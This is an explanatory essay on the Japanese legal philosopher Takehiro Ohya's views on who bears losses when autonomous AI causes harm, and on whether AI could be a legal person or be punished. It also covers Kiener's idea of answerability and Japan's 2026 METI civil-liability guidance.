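# Takehiro Ohya on responsibility and autonomy when AI systems act

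## Ohya and the problem of harm that nobody foresaw

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕) is a legal philosopher at Keio University in Tokyo. He writes, mostly in Japanese, about who should be responsible for the harm when an AI system acts on its own and injures somebody, and about what happens to the idea of personal autonomy once machines help people decide. English-language pages, including Keio's own website, spell his surname both "Ohya" and "Oya".

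Ohya studied law at the University of Tokyo, taught at Nagoya University and moved to Keio in October 2015, according to the profile printed with a 2024 interview in Suzuki (鈴木), *法哲学の視点でAIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the Standpoint of Legal Philosophy"). His interest in the subject is older than the current wave of AI. His entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants (*大屋 雄裕*), lists a project on the autonomous subject in the information society from 2007 and another on the remaking of modern personhood from 2014. He has sat on the Cabinet Office council on principles for a human-centred AI society and on the Internal Affairs Ministry's conference on the AI network society. He also worked on the guidelines for AI businesses that the government issued in April 2024.

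Ohya is a legal philosopher, which explains the scope of his texts. As he told Suzuki, scholars of existing law start from the statutes passed by parliament and argue over how to apply them, and the Supreme Court ultimately decides which reading is correct. Legal philosophers ask what a law, a right or an interpretation is. Ohya gives the example of human rights. When a seller has a right to the price, a particular buyer owes the money, and the seller can waive or transfer the right. A human right has no matching duty of that sort, and its holder can neither waive nor transfer it, so Ohya would rather not class human rights as rights at all.

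In *自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, Agency, Trust"), a talk at the research institute RIKEN, Ohya (2018) warned that bringing him a live legal problem was like asking a professor who studies cancer cells to look at a child's cold. His texts are therefore a poor guide to how a Japanese court would rule on a current case. Ohya says officials wanted him because general-purpose AI did not exist yet and there was no statute about it to interpret, so someone had to start from the concepts.

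### The designer, the user and the victim

Ohya set out the problem most compactly in *自律と責任における顕教と密教* ("Exoteric and Esoteric Doctrine in Autonomy and Responsibility") (Ohya [大屋], 2016), a two-page outline of 2 February 2016 that the Internal Affairs Ministry put on its website. He lists the problem under "typical concerns", the worries that people commonly have about AI and law, and argues in the rest of the outline that lawyers already have ways of dealing with them. The notes are terse, often with only half a line for each step of the argument.

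Questions of liability usually start with negligence, which makes a person liable for harm that she could and should have foreseen and avoided. For example, an engineer is negligent if she fits brakes that fade in the heat and should have tested them on a hot day. The rule works well for a machine whose behaviour the engineer settled before it left the factory, but a system that goes on learning keeps changing after that. Ohya suggests that if nobody could predict those changes, negligence may not cover what the system does, though he raises this as a question and does not argue for it.

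The most ambitious AI systems are largely meant to go beyond what their designers expected. Ohya (2024), in *AGIと社会と人類と* ("AGI, Society and Humanity"), uses a reference book's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an intelligence that can solve varied, unknown problems beyond what its designers assumed. By definition, an engineer who succeeds in building AGI has not foreseen each of the things it does.

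How much harm negligence fails to cover depends on how precisely the designer must have foreseen it, which Ohya's outline leaves open. An engineer can predict that a car which learns from traffic will sometimes learn something wrong, but not that a particular car will mistake a strip of wet road for something else on a particular evening. If courts require foresight of the particular mistake, negligence will cover almost no accidents involving learning systems. If a general expectation of mistakes is enough, the designer is at fault simply for selling the car. That amounts to strict liability, which is liability for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Ohya's example of strict liability is Japan's statute on compensation for nuclear damage.

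One response to unforeseen harm is to hold the user responsible, for instance by making a driver liable for a crash that happened while the car was driving itself. Ohya asks what the AI would then be for. A driver who must watch the road every second because she is liable for every mistake gains very little from a car that steers itself. This objection to user liability is strong for full automation but much weaker for partial automation. People pay for cruise control and find it useful even though they remain liable for what the car does.

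Blaming users raises another difficulty, which Ohya came to later, when writing about chatbots. In *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, Ohya (2023) pointed out that people mostly turn to AI for what they do not know or cannot do, such as translating from a language they cannot read, and so they cannot tell a good result from a false one. He was asking whether to trust the output, but the point also applies to blame, since it is hard to see how a user should have foreseen a mistake that she could not have recognised even with the result in front of her.

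If the victim was careless, the loss can fairly stay with her. Excluding those cases too leaves harm that cannot be blamed on the designer, the user or the victim. As Ohya told the RIKEN audience, the loss then stays with the injured person unless the law moves it, and most people find leaving it there intolerable. His own remedy is to treat liability as a rule for sharing out losses. He also lists, among the typical concerns, a more startling proposal to fill the gap (he uses the loanword ギャップ) by recognising the machine as a person.

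That sounds less odd to lawyers than to other people, because legal persons have never been only human beings. A human being is a natural person, while a company is a juridical person, which can own property, sign contracts and owe damages because a statute gives it that standing. Everything else is a thing. Ohya said at RIKEN that some things have a keeper who is responsible for them, as the owner of a badly supervised pet is. With others, such as a volcano, people can only pray, because nobody is responsible for them.

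The law currently treats an AI system as a thing with a keeper, like a dog. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy, applies this to AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and keep a memory. It says that they are not legal subjects and that the Civil Code's rules on agents do not directly apply to them, so liability goes to the developer, the provider or the user. The legal position that produced the worry in 2016 has therefore not changed. The worry is that an AI system will sometimes cause harm that nobody foresaw, as a volcano can, even though the law treats it as something under a keeper's control.

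### A car and an X-ray

Ohya's two best examples come from an undated page on Keio's website (Oya, *AI and Law*). In one, a fully autonomous car causes an accident. He asks who should compensate the victim, and whether there is any point in punishing the car or its AI if the accident happened because the car had learned from incorrect data.

He does not specify where the bad data came from, though this matters a great deal in deciding who is responsible. If the manufacturer trained the car on mislabelled pictures, the case is familiar, because the manufacturer was supposed to check the data and did so badly. The case is harder if the car learned its error on the road, after the sale, from thousands of other drivers who each did nothing worse than cut a corner. The manufacturer did not choose those data, the owner never saw them, and the pedestrian was just crossing the street. Ohya's 2023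 essay describes a similar car, which runs into pedestrians to protect its passenger, and directs any ethical complaint at the manufacturer who designed it. That is sensible where the design explains the behaviour, but it does little to settle who is responsible when the behaviour comes from later learning.

In the other example, an AI that analyses X-ray images misses the shadow of a cancer, and the attending doctor fails to notice the error. The doctor has a licence and a duty of care, but holding her liable could defeat the purpose of using the AI. In the interview with Suzuki, Ohya recommends a very similar use, in which the AI takes out the clearly healthy images so that a doctor who would otherwise tire from looking at thousands a day can concentrate on the rest. If the cancer was in an image the AI took out, the doctor never looked at it. If she is liable anyway, she will have to check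 every image herself, and the AI will no longer save her any work.

This is the same problem the driver faced, with more at stake on both sides. Tired doctors miss cancers too, so a liability rule that discourages hospitals from using the AI may lead to deaths. But if nobody is responsible for the images the AI removed, the hospital has little reason to check how often the AI is wrong. Ohya presents the example as an open problem on the Keio page, where he doubts whether existing civil and criminal law would work in such cases and, if it did, whether people would accept the results.

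### Too many people to blame

Ohya described both cases as technologies that did not exist yet. In 2024, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener opened *AI and Responsibility* with real incidents. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny, and a Tesla in self-driving mode missed a bend and killed two people. Many philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases. An AI system causes harm, but no human meets the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control over what happened and some ability to foresee it.

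Kiener takes the opposite view, that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to explain oneself to those one has harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who does nothing wrong but runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would show them disrespect on top of their loss. He owes them an account of what he did and an acknowledgement that he did it.

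For AI, Kiener imagines Carol, who writes car software that speeds up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns a car with this software, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day they cause one together. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash, and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who each added something must answer for it too. In Kiener's view, a small contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but does not remove it.

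Kiener's argument affects Ohya's problem less than one might expect, because Ohya's 2016 question is about who bears the loss. Kiener separates answerability from strict liability, and on his view someone who took due care can answer in full and still escape both blame and legal redress. Carol and Dan can each give the victim an honest explanation, but the victim still has the hospital bill. Kiener does show that many people stand in a special relation to the harm even when a negligence claim fails, although Ohya's list makes it easy to think that nobody does.

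Kiener concedes that his argument also leads to a practical dilemma, because nobody can call all these people to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Singling someone out looks much less arbitrary if everybody knew the rule before the accident, which is roughly the situation when a legislator imposes strict liability on, say, the operator of a reactor. For a lawyer, then, it may not matter very much whether too few people are responsible or too many, since somebody has to choose who pays in either case.

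### The texts

Ohya makes his arguments in short pieces of quite different kinds, and half a line in a handout is weaker evidence of his views than a page in a journal. The later pieces draw on two book chapters. In a note to the AGI article, Ohya explains that his 2017 chapter "人格と責任" ("Personality and Responsibility") dealt with whether AGI would come in separate individuals, as humans do, and that his 2020 chapter "AIにおける可謬性と可傷性" ("Fallibility and Vulnerability in AI") dealt with whether it could share human vulnerability. He returns to both questions in the article. The 2023 essay repeats an idea from the 2020 chapter, that AI is best thought of as an "althuman", a fundamentally different kind of being, not a superior version of a person.

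The main texts, in order of date:

- **2 February 2016:** *自律と責任における顕教と密教*, a two-page outline.
- **15 December 2018:** *自律・代理・信頼*, a talk at RIKEN, with full text and slides.
- **June 2023:** *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, a magazine essay, also in English.
- **2024:** *AGIと社会と人類と*, an article in the Internal Affairs Ministry's journal on information and communications policy.
- **2024:** *法哲学の視点でAIを考える*, the interview with Suzuki.
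- **April 2024 to March 2028:** a research project on AI and the individual, for which KAKEN has a short official outline; it concerns responsibility when people can no longer decide much without AI.

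## Responsibility as a rule for sharing losses

Ohya starts from the default that a pedestrian hit by a car bears her own loss unless the law moves it. In his 2018 talk he calls this 泣き寝入り, "crying oneself to sleep". Courts and legislators can make whoever caused the harm intentionally or carelessly pay damages, make somebody pay compensation whether or not anyone was careless, or spread the loss over many people through insurance.

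On this account, to hold somebody responsible is to decide who should bear a loss that has already occurred. The everyday view instead treats a driver's guilt as a fact about her at the moment of the accident, which the court tries to discover. In his 2016 outline, Ohya argues that lawyers abandoned this view some time ago, and he points to how courts now judge negligence. They consider what the driver could have known and should have expected, and no longer what she was actually aware of. For example, a driver who sincerely believed that a school street was empty is still negligent if an ordinary careful driver would have slowed down.

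Ohya briefly adds that cognitive scientists have questioned whether people perceive, then judge, then act. If their doubts are justified, a rule that depended on tracing a driver's deliberation would work badly for humans too.

Strict liability, such as that for nuclear damage, does not require even this thinner kind of fault. Fault is therefore only one condition a legal system can use to shift a loss, and legislators can choose another. Since none of these rules requires a court to examine a mind, Ohya infers that they can apply to a being without one. He then asks whether it would be enough to also treat attributing harm to an AI as a condition for sharing out responsibility. He does not defend this last step further in the outline.

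The premise about fault is much easier to defend than the step to AI. A car can be judged by an objective standard as long as there is something to compare it with, such as a careful human driver. But somebody also has to pay, and a car has no money. Unless the law lets an AI own assets, attributing the harm to the AI can only trigger payment by a company, an owner or a fund. Ohya's wording (a "condition" for sharing responsibility) fits this modest reading quite well.

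In a line marked as his own view, Ohya also states in the outline that norms get their meaning after the event. He gives no argument for this there, though the references include his 2006 book on legal interpretation, *法解釈の言語哲学* ("The Philosophy of Language of Legal Interpretation"). Negligence shows how the idea could support his account. A duty to drive carefully does not specify exactly how fast to take a particular bend in the rain, and a court decides what care required there only after a crash. If courts already do this for human drivers, it would not be unusual to decide afterwards what a driverless car should have done. However, people cannot easily adapt to a standard that a court has yet to set.

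### How paying afterwards prevents accidents

Adapting to the standard matters because Ohya wants liability to prevent harm as well as share losses. In the RIKEN talk he takes the mechanism from Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional scholar, and on his slides he credits Lessig's 1999 book *Code* and a 2007 work of his own. A rule attaches a sanction to certain conditions, such as damages to careless driving. People who expect the sanction avoid the act, take more care, or at least try to limit the harm. So a rule that courts apply only after accidents also reduces the number of accidents.

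Ohya stresses that this loop works only if the people bound by the rule can understand it and have a real chance of avoiding what it penalises. His extreme example of an impossible demand is a law that requires people to choose death. The slides link both conditions to Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law*, a 1964 book on what makes a system of rules count as law. Ohya thinks both conditions are in danger as society becomes more complicated and people find it harder to foresee the consequences of their acts.

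A court can assign a loss because of what a driverless car did, but the prospect of that judgment makes a difference only if it reaches a person or company able to alter the car. In Ohya's photograph of the seats at Nagoya's airport, the armrests never leave three seats free in a row, so a tired traveller cannot lie down, whether or not she knows of any rule against it. Lessig calls this kind of control "architecture". Software controls a car in much the same way, and the engineers who write it, unlike the car, can respond to a threat of liability.

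The 2016 suggestion is limited because a loss-sharing rule cannot deter a thing with no inner life, even though it can apply to one. Anyone who wants prevention as well as compensation has to find a person or organisation whose behaviour the rule will affect.

### A loss of ten million yen

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose a driverless car misreads a wet road and hits a pedestrian, who loses 10 million yen in medical bills and wages. The manufacturer has 100,000 of these cars on the road, and they cause ten such accidents a year, for a total loss of 100 million yen. A better sensor would prevent eight of the ten accidents and cost 600 yen per car per year, or 60 million yen for the fleet. It is worth fitting because it would prevent 80 million yen in losses, more than it costs.

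| Rule | Who bears the 10 million yen | Who has a reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The pedestrian | Pedestrians, though they can do little except stay away from the road |
| Negligence | The manufacturer if it should have foreseen and prevented the error; otherwise the pedestrian | The manufacturer, up to the standard it expects a court to set |
| Strict liability | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, even where no court would find it careless |
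| Compulsory insurance for owners | All insured owners, through their premiums | Owners and the manufacturer, if premiums depend on the model |

If a court would expect the sensor, the manufacturer fits it under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, it spends 60 million yen on the sensor and has met its duty, so the two pedestrians whom the cars still hit each year bear their own losses. Under strict liability, it also compensates those two, bringing its total to 80 million yen, still less than the 100 million it would pay without the sensor. The two rules lead to the same cars and the same number of accidents, and differ only in who pays for the remaining accidents.

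Now suppose that the car learned its error after the sale and no test would have revealed it. Under a negligence rule, the pedestrian then bears the loss. Strict liability compensates the pedestrian but meets Ohya's second requirement only in part. The manufacturer had no chance of avoiding that particular mistake, but a company that knows it will pay for mistakes of every kind can lower the car's top speed, keep it off the road in heavy rain, or watch the fleet for near misses. The best argument for strict liability for learning systems is probably that the company needs to foresee only that something will go wrong to take these precautions.

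Insurance compensates the victim reliably, but how well it prevents accidents depends on how insurers set the premium. Each owner pays 1,000 yen a year to cover the ten accidents, ignoring administrative costs. If insurers price each model separately, the sensor cuts the premium to 200 yen, and an owner who pays 600 yen for the sensor is still 200 yen better off. But suppose the country has a million driverless cars, all equally dangerous, and every owner pays the same premium. One manufacturer's sensor then cuts everybody's premium from 1,000 yen to 920, but only its own customers pay the extra 600 yen for the sensor, so few of them would choose to buy it.

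### The government's 2026 guide

Ohya's outline leaves open which of these rules Japan should adopt. So far, the government has mostly explained existing rules. On 9 April 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which covers damage involving AI. The guidance came out of a study group chaired by Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University. METI convened the group because there were few court decisions to go on, and the uncertainty made companies hesitate to develop or adopt AI.

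The guide stays very close to ordinary negligence law. According to the minutes of its first meeting, in August 2025, the group aimed to examine how existing concepts such as negligence and causation apply to AI, without changing them. METI states that the guide creates no new rules and that the courts make the final decision. The guide uses the objective definition of negligence that Ohya describes. How much care a defendant owes depends on the size of the danger, the importance of what is at stake, and the attention expected of an ordinary person in that job.

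METI adds a distinction between AI that assists a human decision and AI that replaces one. With assistive AI, the user owes the same care she would owe without it. A lawyer who relies on precedents supplied by an AI without checking them is judged like any other lawyer who skipped the research. METI cites a 2018 case from Fukushima, in which a driver followed his satellite navigation down a narrow road and scratched his car on overhanging trees. He sued the manufacturers and lost, because he was supposed to judge the road for himself.

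AI that replaces human judgment needs a different approach because no human decision comes between the output and the harm. METI accepts this kind of use only where the AI does something that human checking would make impracticable, and does it at least as safely as an ordinary worker. The user's duty then shifts from deciding carefully to building a sound process and running it properly. METI borrows this idea from Supreme Court decisions on cash machines, in which the bank's duty covered the withdrawal system as a whole. Those cases were about when paying the wrong person discharges a bank's debt, not about accidents, so they support the shift only by analogy.

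One of METI's hypothetical cases resembles Ohya's hospital example. A company uses AI to inspect X-ray images of bags for foreign objects and sends uncertain images to human reviewers, which takes about half the time. The AI misses an object, which then injures a customer. If the company designed the process well and kept checking the AI's performance, METI thinks people did not need to review every image. A hospital could not simply rely on this reasoning, because METI treats AI as assistive wherever regulation requires a human to make the final decision.

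Even there, the study group had doubts about blaming whoever missed the error. One comment in the minutes of its second meeting, METI's *第 2 回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), is that people pay less attention when they work with advanced AI, so a user who overlooks its mistake should not automatically count as negligent. The comment also mentions a foreign lawsuit over a doctor who rejected an AI's correct diagnosis and delayed the patient's treatment.

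The customer with the defective bag still gets her money, because the manufacturer is liable under the Product Liability Act without proof of fault. The Act achieves some of what Ohya wants from strict liability, but according to METI's guide it covers only movable goods. It therefore applies to software that is part of a car or a robot, but not to software supplied alone. The European Union's revised directive, by contrast, includes software.

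The victim must also show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety one could normally expect. For driverless cars, METI describes two competing tests. One compares the car's overall accident rate with that of human drivers, and the other looks at whether the car was safe enough in the situation where it crashed. The tests can easily give different results. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers might hit a pedestrian whom almost any driver would have seen. It would pass the first test but probably fail the second, so the pedestrian would go uncompensated if the first test were used.

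A manufacturer is also exempt from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of delivery could not have revealed the defect. No Japanese court has yet accepted this defence, but METI suggests that AI might produce the first successful case. A company that properly investigated its risks before a freak accident also has a better argument that it was not negligent. So when every company involved took care, some losses will stay where Ohya's default puts them.

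According to a comment in the minutes of the third meeting, from December 2025, the group should make clear that liability rests on human conduct around the AI, such as the developer's control and the user's checks, and not on the AI's operation. By contrast, Ohya's 2016 question suggests that the AI's operation could be enough to shift a loss. METI's approach places liability only on people who could have acted differently, which has the advantage of keeping liability linked to prevention, but it leaves some victims uncompensated.

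The government has since reopened the matter. A panel of 12 experts met for the first time on 24 November to discuss liability and relief for damage, and may report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel is considering AI agents that shop or book travel. It is unclear who is responsible if such an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, wants a framework that "does not create a vacuum of responsibility". The Product Liability Act would not cover these agents because they are software alone.

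### What people believe about responsibility

Ohya's main objection to his own account is that the public does not believe it. He borrows two terms from Japanese Buddhism, in which exoteric doctrine (顕教) is taught openly and esoteric doctrine (密教) is taught only to initiates. In the outline, the exoteric doctrine of responsibility is that autonomous persons exist, choose what they do, and must therefore answer for it. The esoteric doctrine, which lawyers work with, is that responsibility is a rule for sharing losses.

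The exoteric doctrine depends heavily on the body. A body makes it obvious where the responsible person begins and ends, and Ohya mentions two Japanese expressions for taking responsibility, cutting one's belly and bowing one's head. Companies have no bodies, but until now they have always acted through the movements of particular people. Ohya writes that the company "possesses" these people, as a spirit might. Even so, people are often unsatisfied when only the organisation takes responsibility. They want the individual to apologise, and some sue public officials personally for damages.

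In most accidents the two doctrines lead to the same result, so people don't notice the difference. A careless driver who chose to speed, for example, both pays compensation and apologizes. If a driverless car hits someone, an insurer may pay in full even though no person chose the action that caused the harm. The victim's family may then realize that legal responsibility never depended mainly on who chose. Ohya fears that the legal system would lose legitimacy as more people realized this.

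He thinks this would be serious because a legal system works only if the people it governs broadly accept it. He quotes the American scholar Brian Tamanaha, who argued in 2011 that the rule of law depends on officials and citizens obeying voluntarily. Tamanaha held that people do not come to respect law if they believe it burdens one group to please another, or if they find it obscure or foreign. He was writing about developing countries, but Ohya worries that AI could estrange people from the law in a country where they now accept it.

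In the outline, Ohya also gives self-government as the reason people accept outcomes whose justification they could not fully foresee. This reason matters a great deal if norms get their meaning after the event. Someone who learns only in court what care required of her may accept the judgment because she regards the law as partly her own. If she stops regarding it that way, she has little reason to accept the judgment. Ohya ends by asking whether the result might be distrust of the legal system itself and a new Luddite movement, like that of the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. He offers no evidence that this has begun.

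People may not accept loss-sharing once they understand it, but if Ohya is right about prevention, they have to understand it to some extent. A manufacturer that does not know it will pay has no reason to fit the sensor. Manufacturers have lawyers, however, so the incentive could work while everyone else went on believing the exoteric doctrine. That arrangement would be fragile, since one notorious accident could expose it.

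Existing practices give some reason to be less worried than Ohya. The nuclear compensation statute and the insurance that pays injured workers' medical costs are both public, and neither requires anyone to pretend that the person who pays chose the harm. Few people think it absurd that the law makes a dog's owner pay for a bite, even though the dog did not deliberate. Company presidents also bow in apology for accidents in which they had no direct part, and a car manufacturer's president could do the same for an accident caused by a driverless car.

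A public apology of that kind might still look hollow. Kiener's idea of answerability could give it some substance, because it separates the duty to explain oneself to the victim from the duty to pay. An insurer could cover the loss while the engineers who built the car explained what went wrong and what they had changed. Punishing the machine in place of a human apology looks less promising. Hideaki Sato (佐藤英明), in *人工知能の罪* ("The Guilt of Artificial Intelligence"), describes the view that deleting the offending program would satisfy the public's wish for retribution, and the reply that ordinary people would find the idea of punishing an AI outlandish.

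Tamanaha's conditions also suggest that acceptance will depend on who pays, a point missing from Ohya's outline. With the flat premium in the invented example, owners of the safer cars pay for other manufacturers' mistakes, which looks like burdening one group for the sake of another. Leaving the last two pedestrians uncompensated is even harder to defend to them, since other people benefit from the cars. Strict liability puts the cost on the company that sells the cars and, through the price, on the people who ride in them. That seems much easier to justify in public, even to someone who still believes that human drivers should answer for their choices.

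## Whether an AI can be a legal person and be punished

A car manufacturer that pays for an accident is a legal person, although it has no mind or body. In the 2016 outline, Ohya describes the company as an actor without a "soul" that still bears responsibility, and uses it to ask whether a machine could have the same standing. The answer depends partly on what makes a company a person.

German jurists gave two main answers, which Japanese lawyers later adopted. Friedrich Carl von Savigny argued in his fiction theory that only human beings are subjects of rights by nature, and that the law treats a company as if it were one. Otto von Gierke argued in his real-entity theory that a company really exists as a social unit, and that the law recognises something that is already there. Motonobu Goto (後藤元伸, 2020) notes in *続・法人学説の再定位* ("Repositioning the Theories of Juridical Persons, Continued")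 that Japanese scholars usually say this dispute is over because it makes little practical difference, but he objects to that view.

Ohya and another legal philosopher, Kaoru Ando (安藤馨), returned to the dispute in a book of debates, Ando and Ohya (2017), *法哲学と法哲学の対話* ("A Dialogue between Jurisprudence and Legal Philosophy"). Ando holds that groups really exist, and that individuals are groups too. Ohya holds that personality is a fiction. According to the outline, policy considerations determine who has it.

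The two agree that human and corporate persons do not differ in kind, and this point matters more for machines. In the traditional fiction theory, humans are the genuine persons and companies are imitations. Ohya's more radical version holds that humans, too, have legal personality only because a legal order gives it to them. Ohya suggests that if policy already decides legal personality for humans and companies, it could also decide it for "machine intelligence".

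That step relies on Ohya's side of the disagreement. Ando could accept that humans and companies are alike and still ask whether a particular machine forms a real unit of the right sort. There is also the obvious objection that a machine, unlike an ordinary company, contains no people who meet, decide and sign things.

### An estate with nobody in it

Ohya answers this objection in his 2024 article with an example of a juridical person that has no people in it. Suppose an old man dies and leaves a piano, a watch and some debts, and nobody knows whether he has heirs. If the piano had no owner, the first person to carry it off could keep it, but would have to return it if a daughter turned up later. To avoid this, the Civil Code automatically makes the estate itself a juridical person, which a liquidator manages. If the daughter appears, the law treats the juridical person as never having existed.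 If no heir appears, the liquidator pays the creditors, someone who nursed the old man may receive a share, and the treasury gets the rest.

A piano and a watch have no will of their own, so the estate's standing as a legal person can rest only on its usefulness. Ohya calls this instrumental personality (手段的人格性), which a legal system grants because doing so benefits society. Companies have it too. People can pool their money in a partnership without founding a company, but a company is more stable and can last and grow more easily.

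Essential personality (本質的人格性), by contrast, belongs to a being because of what it is. Ohya's example is the argument that dogs and cats feel pain as humans do and therefore have the same right not to suffer it without reason. If that argument succeeds, people may have to stop using animals altogether, even if this makes their own lives much harder. Unlike an argument for instrumental personality, it would not fail because its consequences were that bad.

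Ohya then classes two well-known proposals about robots as instrumental or essential. In May 2016, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in a draft report that robots be made "electronic persons". Ohya reads this proposal as basically instrumental because its purposes were to make taxation easier and to settle claims for damage, although the committee conceded that more autonomous robots might one day raise a question about their nature. The other proposal, which the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discussed in 2013, was to give robots a limited capacity to act, like that of slaves in Roman law. Ohya classes it as essential because the reason offered was that robots are by nature somewhere between animals and ordinary human beings.

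The Roman comparison could also support the instrumental side, because the Roman arrangement was practical. Masters let slaves trade with a fund set aside for the purpose, and creditors could generally claim against the master only up to the value of that fund. Pagallo's later work sounds practical too. Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川裕志, 2025), in a poster for RIKEN, reports that by 2018 Pagallo wanted to avoid full personality for AI and to test limited forms of it in special zones, as Japan has done with other regulations since 2003. Ohya's distinction is therefore more useful for classifying arguments than authors.

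It also narrows what he suggested in 2016. Instrumental personality can be granted as a matter of policy, and Ohya says that even present-day AI could have it if that were convenient. AGI raises the question of whether a machine could be owed personality. He uses 2045 as a working date for AGI but notes that people disagree about when it will arrive and whether it is possible. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental from inherent reasons in much the same way and finds that neither yet justifies making AI a person.

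Essential personality is hard to reconcile with the view that all legal personality is a fiction. If policy decides who is a person, no being can be one in law simply because of what it is. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to treat essential personality as a claim about what legislators owe a being. On this reading, legislators could refuse to recognise an AGI as a person but would wrong it by doing so, whereas abolishing the legal personality of heirless estates would only cause inconvenience.

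Philosophers disagree just as much about what would qualify a being for essential personality. Those who use reason or language as the test exclude some human beings, such as patients in a persistent vegetative state, while those who use the capacity to suffer include many animals. Ohya points out that AI, unlike these animals, is better than at least some humans at reasoning and language but cannot suffer. An AGI might therefore qualify under a test of reason but would fail a test of suffering.

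### The fox who buys mittens

Specialists in private law are more sceptical. Hiroki Okamoto (岡本裕樹, 2020), in *AIへの法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書* ("Private-Law Notes on Giving AI Legal Personality"), agrees with Ohya that the law could make an AI a person. Newborn babies have rights although they cannot judge anything for themselves, companies act through representatives, and the law can limit a juridical person's capacity to certain purposes. But Okamoto thinks giving AI legal personality would be premature, because an AI has no interests of its own.

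Okamoto supports this in the second part of the article with the history of which humans could hold rights. Slaves were human but still counted as things. Equal legal capacity came only after centuries of philosophy about human dignity, and after large numbers of people had begun to trade on their own account. AI has no comparable body of thought to support it and does not trade independently. It does not even set its own aims, since a program that wins at Go does not understand why winning would be good for it. Okamoto illustrates the point with two children's stories by Nankichi Niimi. The fox in *Buying Mittens* would qualify because it brings a coin to a shop, while the fox in *Gon, the Little Fox* only reaches some understanding with a human being, which is not enough for private law.

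Part of this argument is now out of date. By September 2024, Nakagawa thought it increasingly realistic to say that AI could do legally meaningful work of the kind companies do, such as making contracts, and the government's new panel is now discussing agents that shop. However, Okamoto's objection about interests still applies to these agents, because the fox wanted the mittens for himself, while a shopping agent spends somebody else's money on things that somebody else wants.

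Okamoto also doubts that the heirless estate is a strong precedent. It exists to pay off debts and then disappear, which makes it a major exception among juridical persons. The estate does show that legal personality requires no inner life, and Ohya uses it only to show that. But a legislator would need other reasons to create an AI person that stays in business for years.

### One being or many

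If legislators decided that AGI deserved legal personality for its own sake, they would have to know how many persons there were. Ohya explains that human beings are easy to count because they lack direct access to one another's mental states. A woman who stubs her toe feels the pain directly, while her friend has to infer it from her wince or cry. AGI systems on a network, however, might have complete access to one another's states.

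Ohya's example is car navigation. Many units already receive traffic reports and send a server the car's speed and whether its wipers are on, which indicates where it is raining. He imagines driverless cars whose system chooses routes to suit all the traffic on the network and not each car separately. The whole system could be the individual, with each unit only a terminal, but it could equally be a network linking many individual units, as a passenger would naturally think. Because opacity divides humans into individuals, Ohya concludes that beings without it either have no individuals among them or form a single one.

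This matters for voting. If the whole network gets one vote, it has so little influence that it hardly has political rights. If every terminal gets a vote, an enormous number of them will vote the same way and could shut humans out of power. Ohya asks whether any system could avoid both results but does not answer.

Transparency is probably too unstable a test for counting voters. A car that lost its signal in a tunnel would briefly become a separate being, and an operator who wanted more votes could split its network before an election. The problem is much smaller for instrumental personality, because companies are legal persons but do not vote. A legislator who only wanted to create someone for people to sue could register each car or each fleet as a legal person, depending on which made insurance simpler.

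The question of how many persons there are is harder to avoid in criminal law. Koki Nezu (根津洸希), in the summary of his doctoral thesis *AIの刑事責任* ("The Criminal Responsibility of AI"), asks whether each robot is one person or whether all the robots that share information are together one person. Suppose a court orders the reprogramming of a robot that has injured somebody, and the manufacturer sends the same update to thousands of robots that have done nothing. If each robot is a person, this is collective punishment, which modern criminal law does not accept as punishment.

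### Punishing something that cannot be hurt

Ohya's other concern about AGI is that it lacks vulnerability (可傷性), the capacity to be hurt and to die. In the 2024 article he argues that criminal law depends on both victims and offenders being vulnerable. Assault is a crime because the victim can be hurt, and prison is a sanction because it takes years from a life that will end. He cites the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who understood punishment as artificial pain that prevents the pain of crime. An AGI would not die unless somebody built it to, so ten years in prison would not use up any of a limited lifespan. Ohya wants an alternative sanction chosen before the law recognises any such being as a holder of human rights.

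How serious this is depends on the purpose of punishment. In the 2016 outline, Ohya describes a shift in criminal law from retribution towards prevention. Retribution blames offenders for their decisions, in proportion to the crime, so it presupposes that they are autonomous persons. Prevention manages the risk of further harm. It need not improve the offender, and Ohya mentions the death penalty as a way of isolating someone absolutely. A court concerned only with prevention can order a dangerous car off the road without considering whether the car can experience the order as a punishment.

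In his 2017 book with Ohya, Ando defends prevention by appealing to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, which is why people handle it carefully. Ando argues that the law can likewise respond to a person's disposition to cause harm. Ohya replies that the state could then intervene before any crime had occurred, and he points to the severe side effects of Soviet criminal justice, which put such a theory into practice. He admits that Ando would welcome early intervention, and that the public often demands it in cases of stalking and child abuse.

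Ohya's worry about early intervention hardly applies to a car that has learned to misread wet roads, since nobody thinks the manufacturer should wait for a death before recalling it. It would apply if the car's AI had essential personality, because the recall would then amount to locking up a person who had not yet done anything. A recall is not really punishment, though. In the article on AI and guilt, Sato reports the view that purely preventive measures, such as destroying a dangerous AI, are not punishment because they express no blame.

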